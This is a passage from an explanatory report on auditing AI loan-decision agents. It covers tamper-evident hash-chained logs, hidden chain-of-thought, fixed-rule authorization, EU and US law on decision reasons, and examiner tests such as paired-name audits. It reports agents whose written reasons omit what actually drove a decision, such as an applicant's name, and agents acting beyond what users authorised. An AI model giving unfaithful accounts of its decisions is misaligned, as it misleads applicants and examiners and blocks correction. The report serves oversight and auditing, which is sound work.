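A successful replay does not show that a decision was sound, because an agent that penalises a certain name may do so every time. *DFAH-Bench* tested two checkers, each built on a language model, that had to allow, block or refer a banking agent's proposed actions. Khatchadourian wrote the rules for these verdicts, so the right answers were known. The more consistent checker (98.7% against 93.1%) followed the rules much less often (54.5% against 82.6%).

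Replays can also agree perfectly when the record is incomplete. In another experiment, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, and then all the tool calls, from the records of 48 runs by two small models. Agreement stayed at 100% because every record had lost the same entries. Comparing each record with a separate list kept by the software that carried out the calls revealed every deletion. But the record and the list came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed an error that affected both. Someone examining the loan log would do better to compare line 2 with the list of requests kept by the system that stores the bank statements.

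### Proving that nobody has changed the log

The examiner also needs to know that the lender didn't edit the log after the complaint arrived. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a text, can provide evidence of this. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, even a small change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

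Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, link the fingerprints into a chain to protect the records of agents that bargain over insurance and supply contracts. If cᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of that entry is

hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of text. For the loan log, the procedure would be:

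1. Software hashes line 1 to get h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the text of line 2 and hashes the result to get h₂.
3. It continues in the same way to h₇, which therefore depends on all seven lines.
4. It sends h₇ to a place the lender can't alter, such as a regulator's server or a public blockchain.

Suppose an employee later lowers the income in line 4 from 4,000 to 3,600 to make the refusal look better justified. The table shows what happens when the examiner recomputes the chain. The fingerprints in it are invented and much shorter than real ones.

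| Line | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5e21 | 5e21 |
| 4 | a90c | 17f3 |
| 5 | c4d8 | 8b60 |
| 6 | 02be | e95a |
| 7 | 7f13 | 3c0d |

The last fingerprint, h₇, no longer matches the copy stored outside the lender, so the examiner knows that the log has changed. If the lender had the only copy, the employee could recompute the chain from line 4 onwards and replace all the old fingerprints, and the examiner would find no mismatch. Roy and Singh periodically send their latest fingerprint to a public blockchain, so someone could still rewrite entries added since the last one was sent.

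The records are also arranged in a Merkle tree, which combines their fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. Checking one record among a million then takes about 20 fingerprints. A lender could let an applicant verify one log without revealing anyone else's.

The chain and the fingerprints do not show whether the log is true. If the model wrongly counted a one-time payment of 150 as a regular debt, the chain protects the false total of 1,840 from later changes, just as it would have protected the correct 1,690. If the applicant's name affected the decision and the model never mentioned it, the chain proves only that nobody removed such a mention afterwards. A matching fingerprint for DOC-2 shows that the payslip is the one the agent received, but not that it belongs to the applicant.

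People may read more into such records than this. In Roy and Singh's user studies, trust scores were 27% higher when a trail of the agent's decisions was available. A lender that advertises a tamper-evident log could gain the same trust for reasons nobody has tested.

### Reasoning that the lender never receives

A hash chain can protect only what the lender has, and a lender that rents its model may not have the chain of thought. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking text, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. The newest models return neither by default. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening a coding agent's saved records to read its reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature with no text.

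According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, customers see only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3, for safety reasons. The summary can also be missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported a response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries.

With a current Claude model, the lender could store four things that bear on the reasoning:

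| What the lender can store | Where it comes from | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the thinking | A different model | The main ideas, as that model condensed them |
| Encrypted thinking | The model that decided, encrypted by Anthropic | Nothing, unless Anthropic decrypts it |
| Number of tokens billed | Anthropic's software | Roughly how much the model wrote, including hidden text |
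| Reasons in the answer | The model that decided, after its hidden thinking | What the model offered as its justification |

The lender could include the encrypted text in its hash chain and later prove that it hadn't changed, although nobody at the lender could read it. Anthropic's servers decrypt the text when the lender sends it back during a conversation, so an examiner might in principle get the readable version from Anthropic.

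The lender may not be able to get around the restriction by telling the agent to write out all its reasoning in the answer, because Anthropic warns that several of its models might refuse such attempts to draw out their internal reasoning. Asking for a brief justification is probably acceptable, but FINOS's advice to have agents write out their reasoning before each tool call could come close to the kind of request the models might refuse.

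Hidden reasoning also rules out tests that alter a written step. A lender can't alter Claude's hidden thinking, because Anthropic's servers ignore any text a customer puts in the empty field. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the lender could store the raw chain of thought and alter it. That text would still be the model's own account, but a tester could examine how the changes affect the decision.

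### Letting fixed rules decide

Many of these problems disappear if the model only proposes an action and ordinary software decides whether to allow it. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe a design in which the agent can do no more than submit a proposal in a fixed format. Software then checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy, the limits and any required approvals. It returns a permission or a denial with a reason code. A permission is a single-use token that contains a hash of the exact proposal. The system that carries out the proposal I at time t requires all of the following:

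Execute(I, t) = 1 ⇔ the token is authentic, it matches h(I), t is before its expiry, and nobody has used it.

If someone changes the amount or the recipient after the check, h(I) changes and the token stops working.

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 invented cases, of which 36 were attempts to get an unauthorized action through. An agent with direct access carried out all 36, a version that checked the policy in the agent's own software carried out 20, and the separated design carried out none. All three accepted the eight valid proposals. A replay from the stored inputs reproduced the separated design's control decision in all 48 cases. Replay was impossible for the other two because they didn't keep the necessary records. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how it would perform in a bank, because no language model took part in the test.

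The record keeps the model's rationale only as background for diagnosing problems. The official explanation is the reason code, which explains the authorization. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not satisfy a duty to explain the underlying economic decision. Their tests concern actions the software should have blocked. A wrongful refusal pays out no money, so a lender would need another rule that allows refusals only on specified grounds.

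In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a system that compares several possible actions. It removes those that break a policy, ranks the rest and picks the best. It then stores a "decision artifact" that lists the options, the rule that eliminated each rejected option and the final choice. For the loan, the artifact could show that the policy ruled out approval at 46%.

Chernov tested a prototype on public rules for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many computers. Using only the artifacts, Chernov derived the same choice in all 10 cases. The artifacts contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log contained the answers to two. Some of those questions are about rejected alternatives, which favours a system that considers them. The derivation takes the recorded policy results as given. It confirms that the system picked the top-ranked option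 among those marked as passing, but it would not reveal that the software had marked one wrongly. In a separate test of the policy checks, the prototype's verdicts matched the published ones in all 42 cases it could express. Chernov didn't evaluate how well the system ranks options.

Writing the rules was harder than applying them. Chernov's first rule language could express only 3 of 49 policies, because most real policies apply to every item in a collection, which the language couldn't express. An extended version could express 28. It still can't count or add, so it could compare an already calculated debt ratio with 43%, but another program would have to add up the debt payments.

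Replacing the fixed rules with a second language model would avoid this limit but let the agent's account influence the check again. In one *DFAH-Bench* test, a checking model had to decide whether a banking agent could grant an expired referral offer. A fixed rule could check this by comparing two dates, without using the agent's written rationale. The model allowed the action in 18 of 20 requests that included the rationale and in 1 of 20 that did not. Removing the rationale also shortened the input, which may explain part of the difference.

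For the loan, the rule could be

refuse if D / I > L,

where D is the monthly debt payments, I is the monthly income and L is the limit. With D = 1,840, I = 4,000 and L = 0.43, anyone can derive the refusal again years later, even if the model no longer exists and nobody ever saw its chain of thought. But if the model counted the one-time 150 in D, the rule will produce the same wrong refusal every time.

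Even if the lender stores the list of payments behind D, the model might list different payments on another run, and the lender could find this out only by running it repeatedly. When the policy leaves an application to judgment, there is no formula to recompute.

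## What laws and supervisors require a record to show

The applicable law determines how much a lender has to keep and how much of it has to be true. Some laws require only a record of what the system did. Others give applicants a right to an explanation they can understand and contest, and a US credit rule requires the lender to state the factors it actually considered. The software-written lines of the loan log supply most of a record of events. A duty to give the true reasons is harder to meet, because the lender can't tell from lines 4 to 6 alone whether their contents are true.

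### Records of events

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule on logs. The official wording in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Logs from these systems must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

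Article 12 doesn't require a model to record its reasons, or a company to keep them. The loan agent would count as high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. But only lines 1 to 3 and line 7 of its log record events, so a lender that deleted lines 4 to 6 would probably still comply. The duty may not apply to a trading agent at all because, as Ren and colleagues note, algorithmic trading isn't on the list.

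Under Article 19, the company that provides the system must keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 puts a similar duty on the company that uses it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. If an applicant complains after seven months, the lender may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law sets a longer period.

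These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. A private company's system already in use on the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launched its agent in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from the logging rules until it made such a change, though replacing the underlying model might well count as one.

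The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay partly to late technical standards. Two of these, both still drafts in 2025, cover logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970, on logs for AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European one could matter more because, once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the Act. If the final version specified reasoning text, companies would have a strong incentive to keep that text even though Article 12 doesn't mention it.

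American securities law is stricter about tampering. Ren and colleagues describe the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which since January 2023 has given broker-dealers two ways to keep electronic records. They can use storage that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate any changed or deleted record. A hash chain could help show that a firm had met the second option by revealing changes, but it could not restore the original record. The rule protects the firm's books but does not specify whether they include an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory and reasoning.

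US lenders have a broader duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For 25 months, they must keep a consumer loan application, the statement of reasons and any other recorded information used in evaluating the application. Regulators wrote this with credit reports and an officer's notes in mind, but an agent's written reasoning can influence its decision, so it arguably also counts as information used in the evaluation. If so, lenders would have to keep that reasoning even though the AI Act would let them discard it.

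### An explanation the applicant can contest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The leading European case on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. CK asked how the agency had reached that result.

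The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. That score showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that the explanation was contrary to the facts, because the profiling behind the refusal must have produced an unfavourable result. An auditor would recognise the problem of an explanation that is easy to follow but apparently describes a different calculation.

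An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed requiring the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account against other people's results.

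The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand, but it didn't adopt this list as a minimum. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The system's complexity didn't excuse a failure to explain it. If the Austrian court confirmed the mismatch, the agency would have to explain how the real profiling had produced its result and why that result differed from the one it had given her.

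Sending the applicant the log may therefore not be enough. The fictional log is short enough to read, but a real agent may make dozens of tool calls, and a full list of them would be the kind of step-by-step description the judges rejected. The lender has to choose which steps to include and explain them in plain language. The word "actually" limits that choice, because even a clear summary of lines 4 to 6 would be wrong if the ratio hadn't produced the refusal.

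The judges also suggested that the Austrian court could accept, as such an explanation, a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the lender might write that with debt payments of 1,720 a month instead of 1,840, the ratio would have been 43% and the agent would have approved the loan. Anyone can check the percentage, but the lender would need a counterfactual test of the model to support the claim that the agent would have approved the loan.

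This kind of statement can also be true and still omit an important fact. Suppose the agent would have approved the same application at 1,720, and would also have approved it at 1,840 under a different name. The lender could truthfully report the first fact and omit the second, perhaps because nobody there had tested it. The judgment rules out explaining a procedure the lender didn't apply, but it doesn't set out how anyone should discover that an explanation is incomplete.

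The ruling helps a regulator obtain the evidence. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. Under the GDPR, an authority can also obtain information from a company that processes data on the lender's behalf. If the lender rents its model, that could include the model's provider, which may hold reasoning that the lender has never received. The case concerned a scoring formula, so how far the ruling extends to a language model's hidden reasoning is untested.

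The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, so it covers the fictional lender, whose refusals no employee reviews. Having an employee review them may not remove the duty, because the same court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers cases where a person makes the final decision using a high-risk system's output. It entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if they consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so the GDPR would take precedence for the fictional refusal. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", but a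 court could read that requirement into it because a false explanation is hardly meaningful.

The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III but didn't amend Article 86, which is in another chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today would probably face the objection that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

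### The factors a US lender actually considered

Regulation B comes closest to requiring a faithful account. When a US lender refuses a consumer loan, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

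If an agent refused someone mainly because of their writing style, the notice would have to include that reason. This is plausible, because Arcuschin and colleagues found that models favoured loan applications written in good English or a formal tone. A ratio of 46% would be a legitimate reason for refusal, but citing it would break the rule if it hadn't been a factor in the decision.

In other respects the rule is less demanding than the definition of faithfulness. A notice covers only the principal reasons, and the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In a borderline application, the debt ratio might count most against the applicant while the applicant's tone makes the difference between approval and denial. The commentary doesn't make clear whether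 tone is then a principal reason.

For a conventional scoring system, the commentary describes ways to find the principal reasons. One is to take the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, work out their average points for each factor, and see where the refused applicant fell furthest below them. If *s* is the applicant's score on a factor and *m* is that average, the shortfall is *m* − *s*. Here is an invented example:

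| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Length of residence | 12 | 11 | None |

The lender would give the debt ratio as the main reason and perhaps add length of employment. It could instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which might rank the reasons differently. So even here the law accepts an approximation, but one based on the numbers that produced the score.

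A language model doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender has none to subtract. Regulation B would probably treat the agent as a "judgmental system", which covers any method other than a statistically sound scoring system. The reasons must then relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. That wording suits a loan officer, but the agent had the whole bank statement in its input, including the names of people who sent money, and in a loose sense it reviewed all of it. If "reviewed" meant no more than that, a lender could give almost any unfavourable line in the file as the reason. The general requirement of accuracy counts against this reading, as does the guidance on the regulation's sample forms, under which a lender can't tick the nearest listed reason if it isn't the one it used.

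Fixed rules make the duty much easier to meet. If ordinary software refuses every application with a ratio over 43%, the ratio is an automatic-denial factor under the commentary, and the lender must disclose it. If the figures that go into the rule are right, the lender can give that reason with confidence because the rule fully explains the refusal. When a system combines scoring with judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. By analogy, if an application at 40% passed the fixed rule and the agent then refused it on judgment, the lender would have to find out why the agent refused it, and couldn't cite the ratio merely because the software had calculated one.

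The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these duties to complex algorithms and took the position that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no excuse. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders using AI couldn't simply rely on the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents in one notice. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final.

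The duty that the circulars interpreted still exists without them. As of August 2026, the official commentary still contained the words "actually considered", with no exception for AI. But lenders and applicants' lawyers can no longer cite a current circular that explains what this means for a language model.

A more recent change may matter more. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, from 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it had worse results for one group, even if the lender never considered group membership. Lenders still may not treat an applicant worse because of religion or sex. An applicant who relies on Regulation B therefore has more need to show that the characteristic itself influenced the decision, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that models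 seldom mention that kind of influence.

### When recorded reasons turn out to be contrived

The rule that holds US agencies to the grounds they relied on comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert the shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission said it was applying principles that courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases didn't support the Commission and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time drawing on its own experience of such reorganisations, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

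*Chenery* is a limited model for auditing agents because, under the second ruling, an official who already knows the result can write a better justification and pass review.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court went further. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He gave his reason in writing at the time, and had a supporting letter from the Department of Justice, which requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that the evidence before him could reasonably have supported the decision.

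But emails and testimony showed that the Secretary had wanted the question since soon after he took office, well before the letter. His staff had looked for another department to request it, trying the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office at the Department of Justice without success before the Department of Justice's civil rights staff made the request. By five votes to four, the Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and it sent the matter back to the agency.

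In the terms used for citations, the Secretary's use of the letter was supported but not faithful. The letter was genuine and said what he claimed, but he had settled on the question before it existed. A reviewer who checked only whether the letter backed his memo would have found no problem. Evidence from outside the official account exposed the mismatch. A model doesn't email colleagues, so an auditor would have to get comparable evidence by testing it.

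The Court kept its judgment narrow, however, stressing that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Regulation B is stricter, since a lender that gives one true principal reason but conceals another still breaks the rule. These court cases bind government agencies, not private lenders, so they would apply directly only if an agency used such an AI agent, for example to decide on benefits.

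### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors could in principle provide the missing way to check whether required reasons are true. But the main US guidance on checking banks' models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, has a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which had set the standard since 2011.

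The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that don't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a lender used a rule that compares debts with income to make the decision instead of its agent, the decision would therefore probably still fall outside the guidance. Excluding the rule makes sense because anyone can check it by hand. For the agent, the Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out suitable controls from their own risk management practices.

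SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even where it applies, supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Some of its ideas would suit an agent. One is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. Another is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. That could show whether the borrowers an agent approved repaid their loans, but not why the agent refused other applicants.

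KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The UK and Canada have taken a different course, as Ren and colleagues describe, and apply their general principles to AI models:

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SR 26-2 | SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | Guideline E-23, from the banking supervisor OSFI |
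| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024, amended April 2026 | From May 2027 |
| Does it cover AI agents? | No | It covers AI models that inform business decisions | It covers AI and machine learning explicitly |
| What sets the depth of review | The model's purpose and the bank's exposure to it | A rating for materiality and complexity | A rating for the model's weaknesses and the impact it could have |

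A British bank that used the loan agent would therefore have to rate the agent's risk and validate it to match, while SR 26-2 contains no such instruction for a US bank with the same agent. Agents are hard to rate because, as Ren and colleagues point out, supervisors usually judge a model's importance by its documented use, and an agent can start calling new tools or reading new data after a change to its prompt. The bank's file might still describe an assistant that checks payslips after the agent has begun to refuse loans.

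Securities supervisors have addressed agents more directly. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, holds firms fully responsible for trading algorithms they get from others, so a firm couldn't blame the company that rents it a model. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain the AI they use. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in December 2025 about agents that act beyond what the user authorized or intended. It expects testing, monitoring and human oversight.

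Ren and colleagues reviewed these and other supervisory texts and found that none prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test an agent's account of its own decisions. An examiner who received the loan log today could require the lender to show that it actually considered the debt ratio, but the texts don't specify what evidence should count.

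## How a regulator could test a log

An examiner who wants to know whether the debt ratio led to a refusal can change what the loan agent reads, run it again, and compare the decisions and the logs. Four tests of this kind would cover most of what is in the log and some of what is missing from it. The examiner needs a test copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, search software and settings as the one that decides real applications, but not the model's weights or its hidden chain of thought.

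| Test | What the examiner changes | What the examiner needs besides the test copy |
|---|---|---|
| Document removal | Takes out a cited document | Control over the search index and the lender's instructions |
| Document change | Replaces the policy limit | Permission to edit every place where the limit appears |
| Paired applications | One irrelevant trait, such as a name | Realistic applications, and the logs for both versions |
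| Prediction | A few facts in the application | Readers who haven't seen the agent's new decisions |

The lender is fictional and every figure for its agent is invented. Figures credited to named studies are real.

### Removing a document

The examiner draws 400 refusals at random from those in which the agent cited section 4.2 for the 43% limit. In each case the agent had also retrieved a policy section that it didn't cite, for example on joint accounts. The agent then decides each application three more times. The examiner counts any outcome other than a refusal as a flip, including a message that the agent can't find the limit.

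| Run (invented figures) | Flips out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 24 | 6% |
| Uncited document removed | 32 | 8% |
| Cited document removed | 180 | 45% |

The 45% flip rate overstates the effect of removing section 4.2, because some refusals flip when nothing changes and a few more flip when any document is removed. Subtracting the 8% flip rate for removing an uncited document leaves 37 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Khan and Bhuyan's control for the planting probe served the same purpose.

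The uncited section should resemble section 4.2 in length and position, because the layout of the input can affect a model's answer. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73% of some small models' answers, while rerunning the models with a different random seed changed at most 4.2%.

A gap of 37 points is good evidence that section 4.2 influenced many of these refusals, but it doesn't mean that only 37% of the citations are faithful. Suppose a policy summary in the agent's instructions also gives the 43% limit. An agent that originally read the limit in section 4.2 would still refuse without that section, because it could read the summary instead.

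Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents. They found another copy of a needed fact for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. For 32 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, they then hid the passage listed in the answer key but left a copy elsewhere. The model still got 30 right, but only 17 when they hid every copy they had found. The other 13 of those 30 answers depended on a fact in the documents, but hiding only the listed passage would have suggested that they didn't.

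The examiner can therefore repeat the test with every copy of the limit removed. If the flips rose from 180 to 300, that would suggest about 120 more refusals depended on the limit but not on section 4.2 alone. The examiner still couldn't tell whether the agent had read the section or the summary, a problem that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their own test. Some of the remaining 100 refusals might have a different reason, such as a missed payment, and others might be based on a limit the agent remembered from training.

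The test can also make the agent seem to rely on section 4.2 more than it does. If the lender's instructions forbid a decision without that section, every refusal will change when the examiner removes it, even if the agent normally takes the 43% figure from memory. The examiner also has to delete the section from the search index, or the agent may fetch it again.

### Changing the limit in the policy

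To find out whether the agent reads the figure, the examiner raises it from 43% to 50% wherever it appears. The test uses 200 refused applications with ratios between 44% and 49% and no other ground for refusal under the policy. An agent that follows the document should now approve them. The examiner also includes 100 applications with ratios above 55%, which the agent should still refuse. Without these, an agent that approved everyone under the new policy would pass.

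Pres and colleagues give a general form for such expectations. Let f be the agent, x an application with its documents, and g a change to them. If the change shouldn't matter, as with a new name, the decision should stay the same, so f(g(x)) = f(x). They call this invariance. If the change should matter, as with a new policy limit, the decision should change to match, so f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the expected change in the decision. They call this equivariance.

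The examiner records the limit stated in each new log as well as the decision:

| Limit in the new log | Decision | Applications (invented) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Approve | 164 | The agent followed the document |
| 43% | Refuse | 18 | It used its memory, or a copy of the old limit that the examiner missed |
| 50% | Refuse | 14 | Something other than the limit led to the refusal |
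| 43% | Approve | 4 | The stated limit did not control the decision |

The agent followed the new limit in 82% of cases. The 14 refusals that correctly cited the new limit deserve the most attention, because the applicants were within that limit. A clerk who checked the citations would find nothing wrong. Some of these refusals may be chance results, so the examiner should rerun each case several times before drawing a conclusion.

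A good result shows that the agent can take its limit from the policy and act on it. The result may not hold for every new figure, because Abbas and colleagues found that models fell back on memory more often when the altered number was further from the true one. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of diverse documents. So if the old limit appeared once and the examiner inserted the new one in three places, the agent might follow the test policy more closely than the lender's real one.

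The result also applies only to the limit. To test whether the agent reads the payslip, the examiner could raise the income in DOC-2 from 4,000 to 4,600, which lowers the ratio to 40%, and see whether line 4 and the decision change.

### Changing one irrelevant trait

Neither of these tests would reveal that the agent reacts to names. To test for this, the examiner makes two versions of each of 2,500 applications. The finances are identical, but the applicant's name suggests ethnic group A in one version and group B in the other. The agent decides each version once.

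| Invented figures | Version B approved | Version B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Version A approved | 1,310 | 150 |
| Version A refused | 90 | 950 |

In 2,260 pairs the decisions match, so they don't indicate which name the agent favoured. The other 240 do. If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 120 would favour each group. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is

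(b − c)² / (b + c) = (150 − 90)² / (150 + 90) = 3,600 / 240 = 15.

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0001). An examiner who tests 20 traits should use a stricter threshold than the usual 0.05, since on average one harmless trait in 20 would fall below it by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives 0.0025, and the p-value here is well below that. The surplus of 60 flips means group A's approval rate was 2.4 percentage points higher.

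The examiner then reads the logs of the 240 flipped pairs. In 30 pairs, the name appears as a reason in at least one of the two logs, so the mention rate is 12.5%. As with Claude's 12.4% for religion, this figure may be too low because it includes pairs that flipped by chance. If the name caused only the surplus of 60 flips, and all 30 mentions were among those 60, the rate would be 50%.

The share of a flip rate that is noise varies with the system and the decision. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. In a small pilot, repeating the original description altered 5 of 24 decisions, and changing the patient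 to a Black woman on Medicaid altered 6 of 24. Without the repeat runs, the second result might have looked like bias. The pilot was too small to settle whether changing the patient had an effect, and an accidental rewording of one prompt affected both counts.

They also show why a flip rate near the noise level isn't evidence of fairness. Let p and q be the chances of approval for the two versions of one application. The chance that one run of each gives different decisions is

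p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average flip rate on plain reruns + (p − q)².

If p is 60% and q is 50%, plain reruns flip 48% and 50% of the time, an average of 49%. Decisions on the two versions differ 50% of the time. The ten-point disadvantage adds only one point to the flip rate, so an examiner who compared only those rates would probably miss the disadvantage. McNemar's test does better because it uses the direction of the flips, but it can miss a trait that helps some applicants and harms an equal number.

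With about 240 flips in 2,500 pairs, the test would usually detect a shift of 1.7 points or more, so a clean result doesn't rule out smaller effects. The result also applies only to the signal the examiner chose. A name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, and a single name may have associations of its own. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit that used two names for each group to separate the effect of a particular name from that of the group.

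Some agents will pass such a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. They had turned reasoning off wherever they could, so their result may not apply to an agent that writes a log before it decides.

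They also checked that their method could detect bias by planting known disparities in the triage rankings. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An examiner could run the same check by secretly adding a small penalty to the test copy's decisions. If the test misses the penalty, finding no bias in the real agent is weak evidence that it has none.

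### Paired tests of human loan officers

US agencies have long used pairs of testers to test people. In 2013 the CFPB sent testers to ask about mortgages at six BancorpSouth branches in Mississippi, Tennessee and Alabama, according to the Justice Department. In each pair, a Black tester and a white tester posed as first-time home buyers and visited the same branch within ten days of each other. The Black tester had slightly better finances, according to the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry (*BancorpSouth Bank Agrees to Pay More Than 10 Million to Settle Charges*, 2016). On average, loan officers still treated the Black testers worse, for example in the products and cost estimates they offered.

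This was the CFPB's first use of testers to support an allegation of discrimination. The Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development use them too. In housing cases, testers typically pose as people looking to rent or buy a home.

Two human testers differ in more than race, since they have different manners and may meet different officers on different days. Giving the Black tester better finances made it harder to find a legitimate reason for the worse treatment. An examiner can send a loan agent thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, which no agency could arrange with people. But the human tests also covered how a lender treats people before they apply, which a test of completed applications would miss. A regulator would need a separate test for a chatbot that discourages some callers from applying.

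The BancorpSouth tests didn't depend on the officers' explanations, and the paired test of the loan agent would be just as useful without a log. With a log, the examiner can also measure the mention rate and learn whether the lender's own staff could have found the problem by reading the records.

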